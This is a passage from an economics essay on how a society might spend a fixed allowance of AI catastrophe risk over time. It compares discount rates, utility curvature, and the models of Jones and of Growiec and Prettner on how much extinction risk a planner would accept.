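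Whether an allowance of 0.10 would bind depends heavily on the planner's values. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner tolerates very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth, if the value of extra consumption falls faster as consumption rises than it would under logarithmic utility. The rent could easily be zero for such a planner, who might not use the whole allowance.

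Bostrom reaches a very different result by considering only people now alive. If superintelligence raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years, launching it immediately would lengthen their lives on average as long as the chance of annihilation was below 97 per cent. That threshold corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 3.5, or 35 times the allowance. A planner with those beliefs would give up a great deal by keeping to the limit.

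### A limit over a very long future

A permanent limit also requires far lower yearly risks than its size suggests. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes the risk in each period from the cumulative risk over all of them. If the risk is r per century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N. Thorstad calculates that the risk per century would have to be about 1.6 in a million for humanity to have just a one in a hundred million chance of lasting another billion years. The formula gives 1.8 in a million, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

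An allowance of 0.105 corresponds to a 90 per cent chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe. Spread evenly over the same billion years, it permits a risk of about one in a hundred million per century. Thorstad cites an estimate of 16.6 per cent for existential risk from all sources this century. If AI alone posed that much risk, it would count as 0.18 against the allowance and use it up well before the century ended.

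The society can take most of the risk early, as Hotelling's rule recommends, provided that the yearly risk then falls fast enough. In the base case, the yearly risk is less than one in a quadrillion after a thousand years, which would require AI to become almost perfectly safe and stay that way.

Thorstad doubts that people today can do much about risks in the distant future, let alone reduce them by many orders of magnitude. A government that adopts a permanent allowance therefore makes a promise that other people will mostly have to keep. It could instead set a limit for a fixed period, as COSPAR did for Mars. An allowance of 0.105 for the next hundred years would permit an average risk of about 0.1 per cent a year, but would not limit the risks people took afterwards.

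## How the discount rate decides the case for early risk

The base case's discount rate of 3 per cent is only illustrative. With logarithmic benefits, the best first-year risk is the discount rate times the total allowance (ρ × R), so doubling the discount rate doubles the risk a society takes in the first year. The plans for an allowance of 0.10 are as follows.

| Discount rate (ρ) | Risk in the first year | Half the allowance gone after | Left after 10 years | Left after 100 years |
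|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 69 years | 9.0% | 3.7% |
| 3% | 0.3% | 23 years | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 7 years | 3.7% | under 0.001% |

If a company whose investors expect 10 per cent a year controlled the allowance, it would choose something like the bottom row and use 63 per cent of the total within ten years. A society with a discount rate of 1 per cent would use less than 10 per cent in that time. The company could choose its plan even if it were careful and judged the danger correctly. Its owners value a gain thirty years away at only 5 per cent of the same gain today, so they have little reason to save any of the allowance for that long.

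The discount rate also changes how bad a catastrophe looks. An endless future at today's standard of living is worth 100 years of wellbeing at a rate of 1 per cent, 33 years at 3 per cent and 10 years at 10 per cent. If the planner includes this value of survival in the price of risk, as in the earlier two-part formula, the first year's risk falls to 0.06, 0.19 and 0.65 per cent respectively. A planner with a 10 per cent rate still takes about ten times as much risk that year as one with a 1 per cent rate.

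### What a discount rate contains

The rate ρ applies to wellbeing and has two components. Pure time preference gives later wellbeing less weight just because it is later. Background hazard allows for the chance that some unrelated disaster will prevent people from enjoying the benefit at all. HM Treasury's *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis* uses this division, and adds a further term when the benefits are in money. If people grow richer, an extra pound will mean less to them than it does to people today. The full rate for money, r, comes from the Ramsey formula, named after the mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey:

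r = ρ + γ × (yearly growth of consumption)

Here γ is the curvature of utility, which is 1 if utility is logarithmic. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) breaks down Britain's standard official rate of 3.5 per cent in this way, with 0.5 percentage points from pure time preference, 1 from background hazard and 2 from expected growth.

The background hazard should exclude AI. The cumulative hazard H already covers AI risk, so a planner who also added it to ρ would count it twice. A greater danger from AI would then raise ρ, which would perversely strengthen the case for taking more of the risk early.

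A more common mistake is to apply a market interest rate to wellbeing. *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2006) gives figures that show the size of the error. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, consumption grows by 2 per cent and utility is logarithmic, the formula leaves 3 per cent for ρ. After fifty years, people are 2.7 times as rich, so an extra dollar does them 37 per cent as much good. It is correct to discount either that good at 3 per cent a year or the dollar itself at 5 per cent, and both methods leave 8 per cent after fifty years.

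Suppose the benefit is a future year of healthy life, which the planner has already expressed as wellbeing. Discounted at 3 per cent, it counts for 22 per cent of a year today. At 5 per cent it counts for only 8 per cent, but that rate wrongly assumes that good health matters less to people when they have more money. In the base case, using 5 per cent by mistake would raise the first year's risk from 0.3 to 0.5 per cent and use up half of the allowance in 14 years instead of 23.

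The error would grow if AI succeeded. If AI raised consumption growth to 10 per cent a year, the formula would give an interest rate of 13 per cent, and a planner who applied that rate to wellbeing would use half the allowance in about five years. *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* also cautions that the wealth term is valid only for very small changes in people's wealth. Transformative AI would cause larger changes.

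Ramsey warned against confusing the two rates. People also confuse them in the opposite direction. Quiggin (2006), in *Reviewing the Stern Review again*, criticised a New York Times article for implying that a climate report with a near-zero rate of pure time preference must also barely discount money.

### The cake that nobody should start eating

If ρ is zero and the allowance has to last for a fixed period, the best plan is to spend it evenly. In the example with two decades, each would get 5 per cent. A society planning for a century would take a risk of 0.1 per cent a year.

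Without discounting, there is no best plan over an endless future. *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players* (Mitra and Sorger, 2014) traces this result about cake-eating to work by David Gale in 1967. Hotelling's rule then requires the marginal benefit of risk to be the same every year, which means taking the same risk every year. Any constant risk above zero eventually uses up the allowance, while zero risk leaves it unused forever.

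Suppose that a year's benefit is the square root of the risk taken that year. Spreading a total risk of 0.10 evenly over 100 years gives a total benefit of 3.2, and spreading it over 10,000 years gives 31.6. A slower plan always gives a larger total, but a society that kept choosing a slower plan would never take any risk and would get no benefit.

The paradox is less troubling if the first unit of risk in a year has only a finite benefit, b. In the earlier example with a straight-line marginal benefit, no plan can yield more than b × R. Spending R over a century yields 95 per cent of that maximum, and spending it over a thousand years yields 99.5 per cent. A society could therefore choose a long period and lose almost nothing by not choosing a longer one.

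Any positive discount rate also restores a best plan. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, reports the economist Partha Dasgupta's reply that an arbitrarily small rate is enough to meet mathematical objections of this sort. For a risk allowance, however, a tiny rate solves the mathematical problem but not the practical one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that the annual risk of human extinction from natural disasters is below one in 870,000. If ρ were that small, the base-case formula would permit a risk of about one in nine million in the first year, and half of the allowance would take 600,000 years to spend.

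### Koopmans and the doomsday

The economist Tjalling Koopmans found a case in which discounting determines how long humanity lasts. His 1974 paper, *Proof for a Case where Discounting Advances the Doomsday*, considers a constant population that lives on a finite stock of a resource. Everyone dies when the stock runs out, and people need a minimum amount each year to stay alive. They would last longest by consuming only that minimum, but Koopmans sets the wellbeing of such a life at zero. The planner therefore has to weigh people's wellbeing each year against the number of years they survive.

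An extra year of life at a given level of consumption adds that year's wellbeing but takes resources from other years. Without discounting, the best plan keeps consumption constant at the level where the wellbeing gained from an extra year equals the wellbeing lost in the others. With discounting, consumption starts higher and falls to that level just as the stock runs out. Koopmans proved that each discount rate has exactly one best plan, and that a higher rate always makes the stock run out sooner.

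Suppose, for illustration, that the stock is 100 units, that survival takes 1 unit a year, and that a year's wellbeing is the square root of consumption above that minimum. People could survive for at most 100 years. Without discounting, the best plan is to consume 2 units a year and die out after 50 years. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the best plan lasts 40 years. At 3 per cent it lasts 28 years and starts with consumption of 6.3 units a year, and at 10 per cent it lasts less than 15 years.

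An AI risk allowance differs from Koopmans's resource because people can live without spending it. Discounting also leaves the total probability of catastrophe unchanged if society eventually uses the whole allowance and then takes no more risk, but it changes the likely date. In the base case, if a catastrophe happens, it comes after about 100 years on average at a discount rate of 1 per cent, 33 years at 3 per cent and 10 years at 10 per cent.

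### Ramsey and Stern against Nordhaus

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. In an earlier after-dinner talk to a private society, he had sounded more willing to discount the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) reports the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in the paper. A person may care most about their own lifetime and still think that a government should not favor the present over the future.

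The case for Ramsey's public view is that it is impartial. At a pure time preference of 3 per cent, a death from an AI catastrophe a hundred years from now counts for one twentieth of a death today, although the victim loses just as much. Greaves also describes an argument by the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose that Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, and that living in the next would be slightly better for her and would affect nobody else. A planner with a positive pure time preference may still have to call the later life the worse outcome.

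The Stern Review, the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 report on climate change for the British government, followed Ramsey. It set ρ at 0.1 per cent a year, solely to allow for the chance of human extinction from causes unrelated to the climate. With logarithmic utility and growth of 1.3 per cent, this gave a discount rate for money of 1.4 per cent. Most economists who studied climate change were using 4 to 6 per cent, and the difference largely explains why Stern called for immediate deep cuts in emissions while others recommended a gradual start.

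Nordhaus thought that Stern's rate led to absurd conclusions. Suppose scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will reduce world output by 0.01 per cent from 2200 onwards. By his calculation, the Stern Review's method would justify paying 15 per cent of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it. Decisions today would also depend on guesses about the distant future. A risk allowance has the same problem at Stern's rate, because half of it would remain after 693 years. Officials today would be saving it for people in the 28th century, with no idea what those people could do with it.

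Another objection to the Stern Review's discount rate is the sacrifice it would require of people alive now. Nordhaus calculated that the Review's assumptions, applied to the whole economy, would require people to cut consumption by about 14 per cent for the sake of much richer descendants. In the base case, Stern's rate would limit the first year's AI risk to 0.01 per cent, a thirtieth of the usual figure. If AI progress could cure diseases, people who are ill now would give up most of their hope of a cure so that later generations could use the allowance.

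Nordhaus wanted discounting to match what people do in markets. He showed that a near-zero ρ can fit market data if γ is higher. In his climate model, the best carbon price for 2005 was $17 a ton with ρ starting at 3 per cent and logarithmic utility. Lowering ρ to 0.1 per cent raised the price to $159, but also raising γ to 2.25 brought it down to $20. For climate policy, it therefore hardly mattered whether people discounted the future because it was later or because people would be richer then.

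The discount rate matters very much for a risk allowance measured in wellbeing. The next table applies the base-case formula to the assumptions in Nordhaus's example and to three sets that Greaves lists, from Stern, Nordhaus's later work and the economist Martin Weitzman.

| Assumptions | ρ | γ | Growth of consumption | Rate for money | Half the allowance gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 693 years |
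| Nordhaus, 2006 | 3% | 1 | 2% | 5% | 23 years |
| Nordhaus, 2008 | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | 69 years |
| Weitzman, 2007 | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | 35 years |

Nordhaus's two sets of assumptions give the same interest rate, but the allowance lasts three times as long under the second. A planner therefore cannot determine how fast to spend it from market data alone. The comparison assumes that a given amount of AI progress adds as much wellbeing for rich people as for poor ones, which is more plausible if the progress brings a cure than if it brings cheaper goods.

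Another argument for market rates is opportunity cost. A government should not put money into a project that earns 2 per cent if it could earn 5 per cent elsewhere and leave later generations more. This is a good reason to compare the financial returns of AI projects with the market rate, but it does not apply to the allowance itself, because nobody can invest unused risk and earn interest on it. Even for money, the right rate is uncertain. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, doubted Stern's low figure but stressed that economists were much less sure than they seemed about which interest rate to use for climate change.

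### Rates that fall with distance

Some governments discount the distant future at a lower rate than the near future. Britain's official rate starts to fall after 30 years. According to Greaves, a 2005 French report recommended 4 per cent for the first 30 years and 2 per cent after that.

Weitzman had earlier given a reason for this based on uncertainty. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. A benefit in 100 years is then worth either 37 per cent or 0.7 per cent of the same benefit today. The average is 19 per cent, which corresponds to a constant rate of 1.7 per cent. Over ten years the same method gives 2.8 per cent. The rate falls with distance because remote benefits are worth almost nothing at 5 per cent, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1 per cent case. The economist Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that averaging future values instead of present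 values makes the rate rise with distance. Greaves reports that most participants in the debate now accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though they disagree about why it holds.

A discount rate that falls over time can lead a government to abandon its own plan. Suppose that a government discounts the next 30 years at 3 per cent a year and everything later at 1 per cent. With logarithmic benefits, it starts with a risk of 0.17 per cent a year and expects to have 6.7 per cent of risk left in year 30, when it plans to take 0.07 per cent a year. But in year 30, the officials in charge apply the same policy to their own next 30 years. They discount those years at 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent, so they raise the yearly risk to 0.11 per cent, even though they have learned nothing new about AI.

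Under the original plan, half of the allowance would be used up after 60 years. If officials keep revising the plan using the same policy, half is used up after 42 years, and the patient period in each plan never begins. Ramsey noted this problem in 1928. If people used a higher rate for the first fifty years, they would compare the years 2000 and 2050 differently from the people alive in 2000, so he kept the rate constant.

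A government could avoid the problem by starting the lower rate in a fixed year, such as 2056, instead of always 30 years from the present. Every generation would then compare any two years in the same way. But the people of 2056 would have to be more patient about their next 30 years than people today are about theirs, and they could repeal the rule.

### Who carries the early risk

Front-loading puts more of the danger on people alive at the start. In the base case, people living through the first 40 years face 7.0 of the 10 percentage points of risk, and those living from year 60 to year 100 face 1.2. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the two groups face 3.3 and 1.8 points. The first group accepts the extra danger in return for progress that comes in time to help them.

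How early people want that progress depends partly on their age. An 80-year-old who expects to live ten more years has a yearly chance of dying of very roughly 10 per cent. If she cares only about her own life, that chance works like a discount rate, and she would choose the company's plan. A 20-year-old with sixty years left would have a rate of about 1.7 per cent and would make half the allowance last 42 years. Discounting favours haste in some models but not all, and Bostrom finds that it can delay the launch of superintelligence.

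Later generations have no say in how the allowance is spent, and spending more of it early leaves them worse off if the benefits of AI progress disappear with the people who first enjoy them. They inherit a smaller allowance and are less likely to be born. The chance that the world avoids an AI catastrophe until year 60 is 92.0 per cent at a discount rate of 3 per cent, compared with 95.6 per cent at 1 per cent.

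If the benefits last, however, later generations may also want the risk to come early. A cure found in year 1 helps people in every year that follows. Suppose a society plans for 100 years without discounting, and each year's progress produces the same benefit every year until the end. Progress in the first year then benefits people for 100 years, and progress in year 50 for only 50. With logarithmic benefits, the best plan starts at a risk of 0.2 per cent a year and reduces it in a straight line to zero. Although this plan gives everyone's wellbeing the same weight, it uses half of the allowance in 29 years, compared with 50 years if the risk were spread evenly.

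Whether a government should give later generations that equal weight depends partly on whom it serves. Greaves contrasts Stephen Marglin, who held in 1963 that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present members, with Arthur Pigou, who had called government "the trustee for unborn generations" as well as for its present citizens. On Marglin's view, voters who want AI progress in their own lifetimes may use most of the allowance. On Pigou's view, the government would have to show that early progress would benefit later generations enough to make up for the risk that they are never born.

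Marglin's view does not support a company making the same decision on everyone's behalf. A catastrophe would kill people who own none of its shares and cannot afford its products. The standard discounting formula leaves out this conflict because, as Greaves points out, it assumes that everyone alive at a given time is equally rich.

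## Growing benefits against the shrinking value of extra wealth

The base case assumes that a given amount of AI progress is equally valuable in every year. It could become more valuable over time, for example if more hospitals and factories learn to use each new capability. It could also become less valuable, because people gain less from extra wealth as they get richer. Benefit growth, g, is the yearly rate at which this value rises, and it is negative if the value falls.

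Hotelling's rule still requires the marginal benefit of risk to rise at the discount rate. If benefits grow at rate g anyway, that growth supplies part of the rise, so the society can cut its risk-taking more slowly. With curvature σ, yearly risk now falls at the rate

(ρ − g)/σ

and starts at (ρ − g)R/σ. In the base case, benefit growth of 1 per cent lowers the first year's risk from 0.30 to 0.20 per cent, and half of the allowance lasts 35 years instead of 23. At 2 per cent, it lasts 69 years.

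Once g reaches ρ, no best plan exists. If they are equal, growth cancels discounting, which brings back the paradox of the cake that nobody should start eating. If g is higher than ρ, each unit of risk does more good the later the society takes it, even after discounting, so the planner keeps postponing the risk.

An end date solves the problem. Suppose benefits grow at 5 per cent a year, the discount rate is 3 per cent and the society plans for 50 years. The best plan starts with a risk of 0.12 per cent a year and raises it by 2 per cent a year, to 0.32 per cent at the end. Half of the allowance remains after 31 years.

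### What benefit growth is made of

Suppose that a unit of AI progress raises everyone's consumption by 1 per cent, whenever it comes. For richer people, 1 per cent is more money, but each extra dollar adds less to their wellbeing. The curvature of utility, γ, determines which effect is larger:

g = (1 − γ) × (yearly growth of consumption)

The next table applies this formula to an allowance of 0.10, with ρ = 3 per cent and σ = 1. It is an illustration, not a published result, and it assumes that consumption grows at the same rate however the society spends its allowance.

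| Curvature of utility (γ) | Consumption growth | Benefit growth (g) | Risk in the first year | Half the allowance gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 1% | 0.20% | 35 years |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | no best plan without an end date | no best plan without an end date |
| 1 | 2% or 10% | 0% | 0.30% | 23 years |
| 2 | 2% | −2% | 0.50% | 14 years |
| 2 | 10% | −10% | 1.30% | 5 years |

Strong curvature in utility favours early risk. If consumption grows at 10 per cent a year, people are 7.4 times as rich after 20 years. At γ = 2, raising their consumption by 1 per cent then adds less than a seventh of the wellbeing it would add today. Weak curvature favours waiting, because 1 per cent of a larger consumption is more money, which more than makes up for the lower value of each dollar. With logarithmic utility the two effects cancel, so the growth rate makes no difference.

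A high σ (diminishing returns to progress within a year) spreads risk over time, while a high γ (diminishing returns to wealth) brings it forward. With consumption growth of 2 per cent, a society with γ = 2 and σ = 1.67 would follow exactly the same path as one with γ = 1 and σ = 1, so we could not infer either number from how fast a society uses its allowance.

### How large an allowance a planner would choose

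So far, we have taken the size of the allowance as given. In Jones's model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the planner chooses the total risk by deciding how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. In his notation, which differs from that above, g is the growth of consumption under AI, δ is the yearly risk of extinction (the hazard rate h above), and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption.

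Running the AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and danger arrive at once. If people survive, their consumption stays at this higher level forever.

One more year of AI brings growth of g, but it also brings a probability δ of losing everything. Measured in years of consumption, the expected loss is δ × v(c) for each future year of life. Both the gain and the loss apply to every future year, so the discount rate cancels out. The planner should keep going until

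v(c) = g/δ

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. He assumes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and, for illustration, that the yearly risk is 1 per cent. Under these assumptions, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before the planner stops the AI. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, consumption only has to rise by 57 per cent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the planner stops the AI once life is worth five years of consumption. Life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts the AI, whatever the curvature of utility.

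In each answer, the planner sets an allowance of δ × T. The table below extends Jones's calculation to other yearly risks, keeping growth at 10 per cent.

| Yearly risk | Years of AI (γ = 1) | Total hazard chosen (γ = 1) | Years of AI (γ = 2) | Total hazard chosen (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 0.70 | 11 | 0.055 |
| 1% | 40 | 0.40 | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.014 |
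| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts more total risk when AI is safer. Halving the yearly risk from 1 to 0.5 per cent raises the chance of extinction from 33 to 50 per cent, because the planner runs the AI for an extra century. An outside limit of 0.10 on total risk would restrain this planner whenever the yearly risk was below 1.5 per cent. It would never restrain a planner with γ = 2, who would not choose a total above 0.056 at any growth rate or yearly risk.

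Strong curvature in utility means that extra consumption loses value quickly as a society gets richer. A planner therefore uses a given risk allowance sooner, while the gains are worth more, but chooses a smaller allowance because the gains justify less risk. Models that treat safety as a luxury good rely on the same effect.

Jones's simple model also overstates what AI adds, because AI is its only source of growth. If the economy would grow at 2 per cent a year without AI, and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the planner with logarithmic utility stops after about 13 years instead of 40. The planner with γ = 2 never starts, even at a yearly risk of 1 per cent.

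### Why longer lives are an exception

Jones also considers an AI that might extend people's lives. In this richer model, the planner decides once whether to adopt the AI, and the whole risk of extinction comes at that moment. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows at 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The planner would accept at most the following risks of extinction.

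| Curvature of utility (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth is worth so little at γ = 2 because utility has an upper bound. If a year of life at today's American standard provides 6 units of wellbeing, no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to that bound anyway. In Jones's model, the discounted future is worth 325 units without AI and 350 with infinite consumption. A chance of more than 7.1 per cent of losing all 350 units would outweigh the 25 units gained.

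Combining 10 per cent growth with a halved death rate raises the total to 458 units. An extra year of life adds a full year of wellbeing, however rich people already are. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units", since both concern how long people live. The medical gains raise the largest acceptable cumulative hazard from 0.05 to 0.34.

Medical benefits also change how fast a society should use a fixed allowance. With γ = 2 and consumption growth of 2 per cent, a given percentage gain in consumption loses 2 per cent of its value each year, while an added year of healthy life keeps its value or gains slightly. If AI progress mainly makes people richer, society should use half of the allowance in the first 14 years. If it mainly produces cures, the base case's 23 years is a better estimate.

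Bostrom's threshold of 97 per cent depends on superintelligence adding centuries of life. If it added only 20 years to a remaining life expectancy of 40, his formula would give 33 per cent, close to Jones's figures.

Jones finds that caring more about the future can make the planner either more or less cautious. With γ = 2, infinite consumption and an unchanged death rate, cutting the discount rate from 1 to −0.45 per cent lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because more of the future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the same cut raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent. This is partly because births continue at the same rate, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones checks this with a second example in which the number of births is fixed and there is no discounting. Doubling life expectancy then justifies a risk of up to 50 per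 cent.

The blogger harsimony (2024) objects in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* that a planner who values population in proportion to its size can justify almost suicidal gambles. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent, this planner accepts a 52 per cent risk of extinction. The figure falls to 36 per cent if welfare is logarithmic in population, and to 8 per cent with stronger curvature. Anyone who rejects proportional welfare should therefore distrust Jones's highest numbers.

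harsimony also asks what happens to a society that applies such a cut-off at several turning points. Suppose that it accepts a 29 per cent risk to halve the death rate and later has the chance to halve it again. The second cut-off in Jones's model is about 17 per cent, and the two gambles together carry a 41 per cent chance of extinction. At a cut-off, moreover, the expected gain only just makes up for the danger. A society that always gambled at its cut-off would be no better off, on average, than one that never gambled.

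Jones's planner regards a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to lower cut-offs.

### Why two models with the same curvature disagree

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner study AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people and takes over the main decisions. If its goals match human interests, consumption grows much faster than the usual 1.75 per cent a year. Otherwise everyone dies at once. In their main example, growth rises to 30 per cent and the discount rate is 3 per cent. The risk of extinction a planner would accept depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the planner accepts a risk of up to 45 per cent. The limit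 drops to 0.28 per cent at γ = 1.5, the value they consider realistic, and to about one in 87,000 at γ = 2. At γ = 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

These limits fall far more steeply than Jones's, mainly because the two papers use different values of life. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing at zero for someone at bare subsistence, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million at Jones's figure for average American consumption. At γ = 2, it is worth $1.9 billion. The next table shows their example recalculated with Jones's value of six years of consumption for a year of life.

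| Curvature of utility (γ) | Acceptable risk in *The Economics of p(doom)* | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Curvature still matters, but most of the extreme caution disappears. People's ordinary choices between money and safety support a figure much closer to $250,000 than to $17 million. But those choices involve small risks to one person. Growiec and Prettner point out that humanity may reasonably fear its own extinction more than individuals fear death, since births can make up for individual deaths.

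They also consider dangers that come later. If extinction were certain, the planner with γ = 1.5 would accept the AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the yearly hazard instead rose with consumption towards a ceiling, the planner would accept a ceiling of at most about 0.009 per cent. At that rate, it would take more than a thousand years to use up an allowance of 0.10.

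Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. The planner can therefore accept a large risk when the only alternative is to give up the AI, and still pay heavily to make the AI safer. Jones examined this kind of spending in a 2025 paper.

### Who would take the gamble

Jones sets the upper bound on utility to fit American incomes, but poorer people would accept more risk. Suppose that γ = 2, AI brings 10 per cent growth and the risk of extinction is 2 per cent a year. A planner for the United States would not run the AI. In a country with half the American level of consumption, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption in Jones's model. Its planner would run the AI for more than five years and accept a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies, including Americans.

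The direction of this effect is plausible, but the curve is unreliable for very poor people. At γ = 2, it implies that life on less than a seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, is not worth living. Many people in poor countries live on less and clearly value their lives.

AI entrepreneurs may also tolerate more risk than the average person, as Jones warns in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where he is a senior fellow. Growiec and Prettner have the same worry about political leaders and the heads of AI companies. A founder with logarithmic utility could sincerely believe that a one-in-three chance of extinction was worth taking, while customers with γ = 2 would accept only 4 per cent.

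Nobody has observed how people value consumption at 55 times today's level. Economists estimate γ from much smaller changes in income, and most of the estimates that Growiec and Prettner rely on are above 1. Jones prefers such values partly because he dislikes an implication of γ ≤ 1, that infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. This implication is a reason to doubt logarithmic utility at extreme wealth, but it does not establish how quickly the value of extra wealth falls at lower levels.

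### Whether the gains are growing

The cost of using AI has fallen very fast. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that is four times as fast as the fall for DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as for lithium batteries. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, highlights a test of PhD-level science on which the cost of scoring 75 per cent fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. The rate depends on the measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold and 25-fold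 a year for two mathematics tests.

Falling prices do not show that benefits are growing. Someone who spends $1,000 a year on AI saves $923 when the price first falls 13-fold, but only another $71 after a second 13-fold fall. Further price cuts bring large gains only if people find new uses for AI. For a small price cut, buyers gain their spending times the percentage cut, so growth in total spending on AI is a better guide to g than price.

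According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7 per cent. This rise suggests that AI's benefits are currently growing much faster than any plausible discount rate, although investment reflects what companies hope to earn as well as what customers already gain. In an Epoch AI survey from August 2026, one in five American workers said they now gave tasks to AI that they would once have given to another person.

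Test scores are a weaker guide because their growth measures the pace of progress, a, rather than the benefit of each unit. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, compared with 6 points a year for other models. But according to its *Our latest work*, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. If a few missing abilities still hold back many uses, the next units of progress could be worth much more than the previous ones.

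But cheap access to existing AI also lowers the maximum value of taking further risk because, like ordinary research, it gives people a substitute for more advanced and more dangerous systems.

AI investment cannot keep growing rapidly for long, since six more doublings would take it to 90 per cent of American GDP. Suppose that benefits grow at 10 per cent a year for 15 years and then stop growing, with the other assumptions as in the base case. The society should start with a risk of 0.08 per cent a year, raise it to 0.23 per cent by year 15 and then reduce it by 3 per cent a year. It would have used half of the allowance after 30 years, only seven years later than if benefits did not grow.

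## When risk per unit of progress is falling

The base case assumes that a given step in AI carries the same risk whenever developers take it. Better ways to train, test and monitor AI systems could lower k, the risk per unit of progress. Suppose k falls at a constant yearly rate θ, whatever developers do. In practice, they may learn some of what they need to lower k only by deploying systems. At θ = 10 per cent, k halves about every seven years, and a step that carries a 1 per cent risk today would carry 0.37 per cent in ten years.

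Whether falling risk per unit of progress is a reason to save the allowance for later depends on how quickly the benefits of progress diminish and how long they last.

### More progress later, but not always more risk

When k halves, a unit of risk allows twice as much progress. But if a year's risk stays the same, that year already has twice as much progress, so it gains less from the next unit. With logarithmic benefits (σ = 1), the value of the next unit of progress halves, so a unit of risk does as much good as before. At σ = 0.5, the value of the next unit falls by only 29 per cent, so a unit of risk does 41 per cent more good. At σ = 2, it falls by 75 per cent, so a unit of risk does half as much good.

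The following derivation, which is an illustration and not a published result, turns this into a rule. With constant curvature, an extra unit of progress in year t is worth e^(gt) × a^(−σ). A unit of risk yields 1/k units of progress, and a = h/k, so the marginal benefit of risk is

e^(gt) × h^(−σ) × k^(σ−1)

Hotelling's rule requires this to rise at the discount rate, ρ. The first factor grows at g. The second grows at −σ times the growth rate of h. The third grows at (1 − σ)θ, because k is falling. Setting the sum equal to ρ shows that yearly risk changes at the rate

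(g − ρ + (1 − σ)θ)/σ

Progress is h/k, so it grows at (g − ρ + θ)/σ a year, which is θ faster than risk. A higher θ therefore shifts progress towards later years, but it shifts risk towards later years only if σ is below 1. The next table uses an allowance of 0.10, with ρ = 3 per cent, θ = 10 per cent and no growth in benefits.

| Curvature (σ) | Yearly change in risk | Yearly change in progress | Risk in the first year | Half the allowance gone after | Same, if k stays constant |
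|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +4% | +14% | no best plan without an end date | no best plan without an end date | 12 years |
| 1 | −3% | +7% | 0.30% | 23 years | 23 years |
| 2 | −6.5% | +3.5% | 0.65% | 11 years | 46 years |

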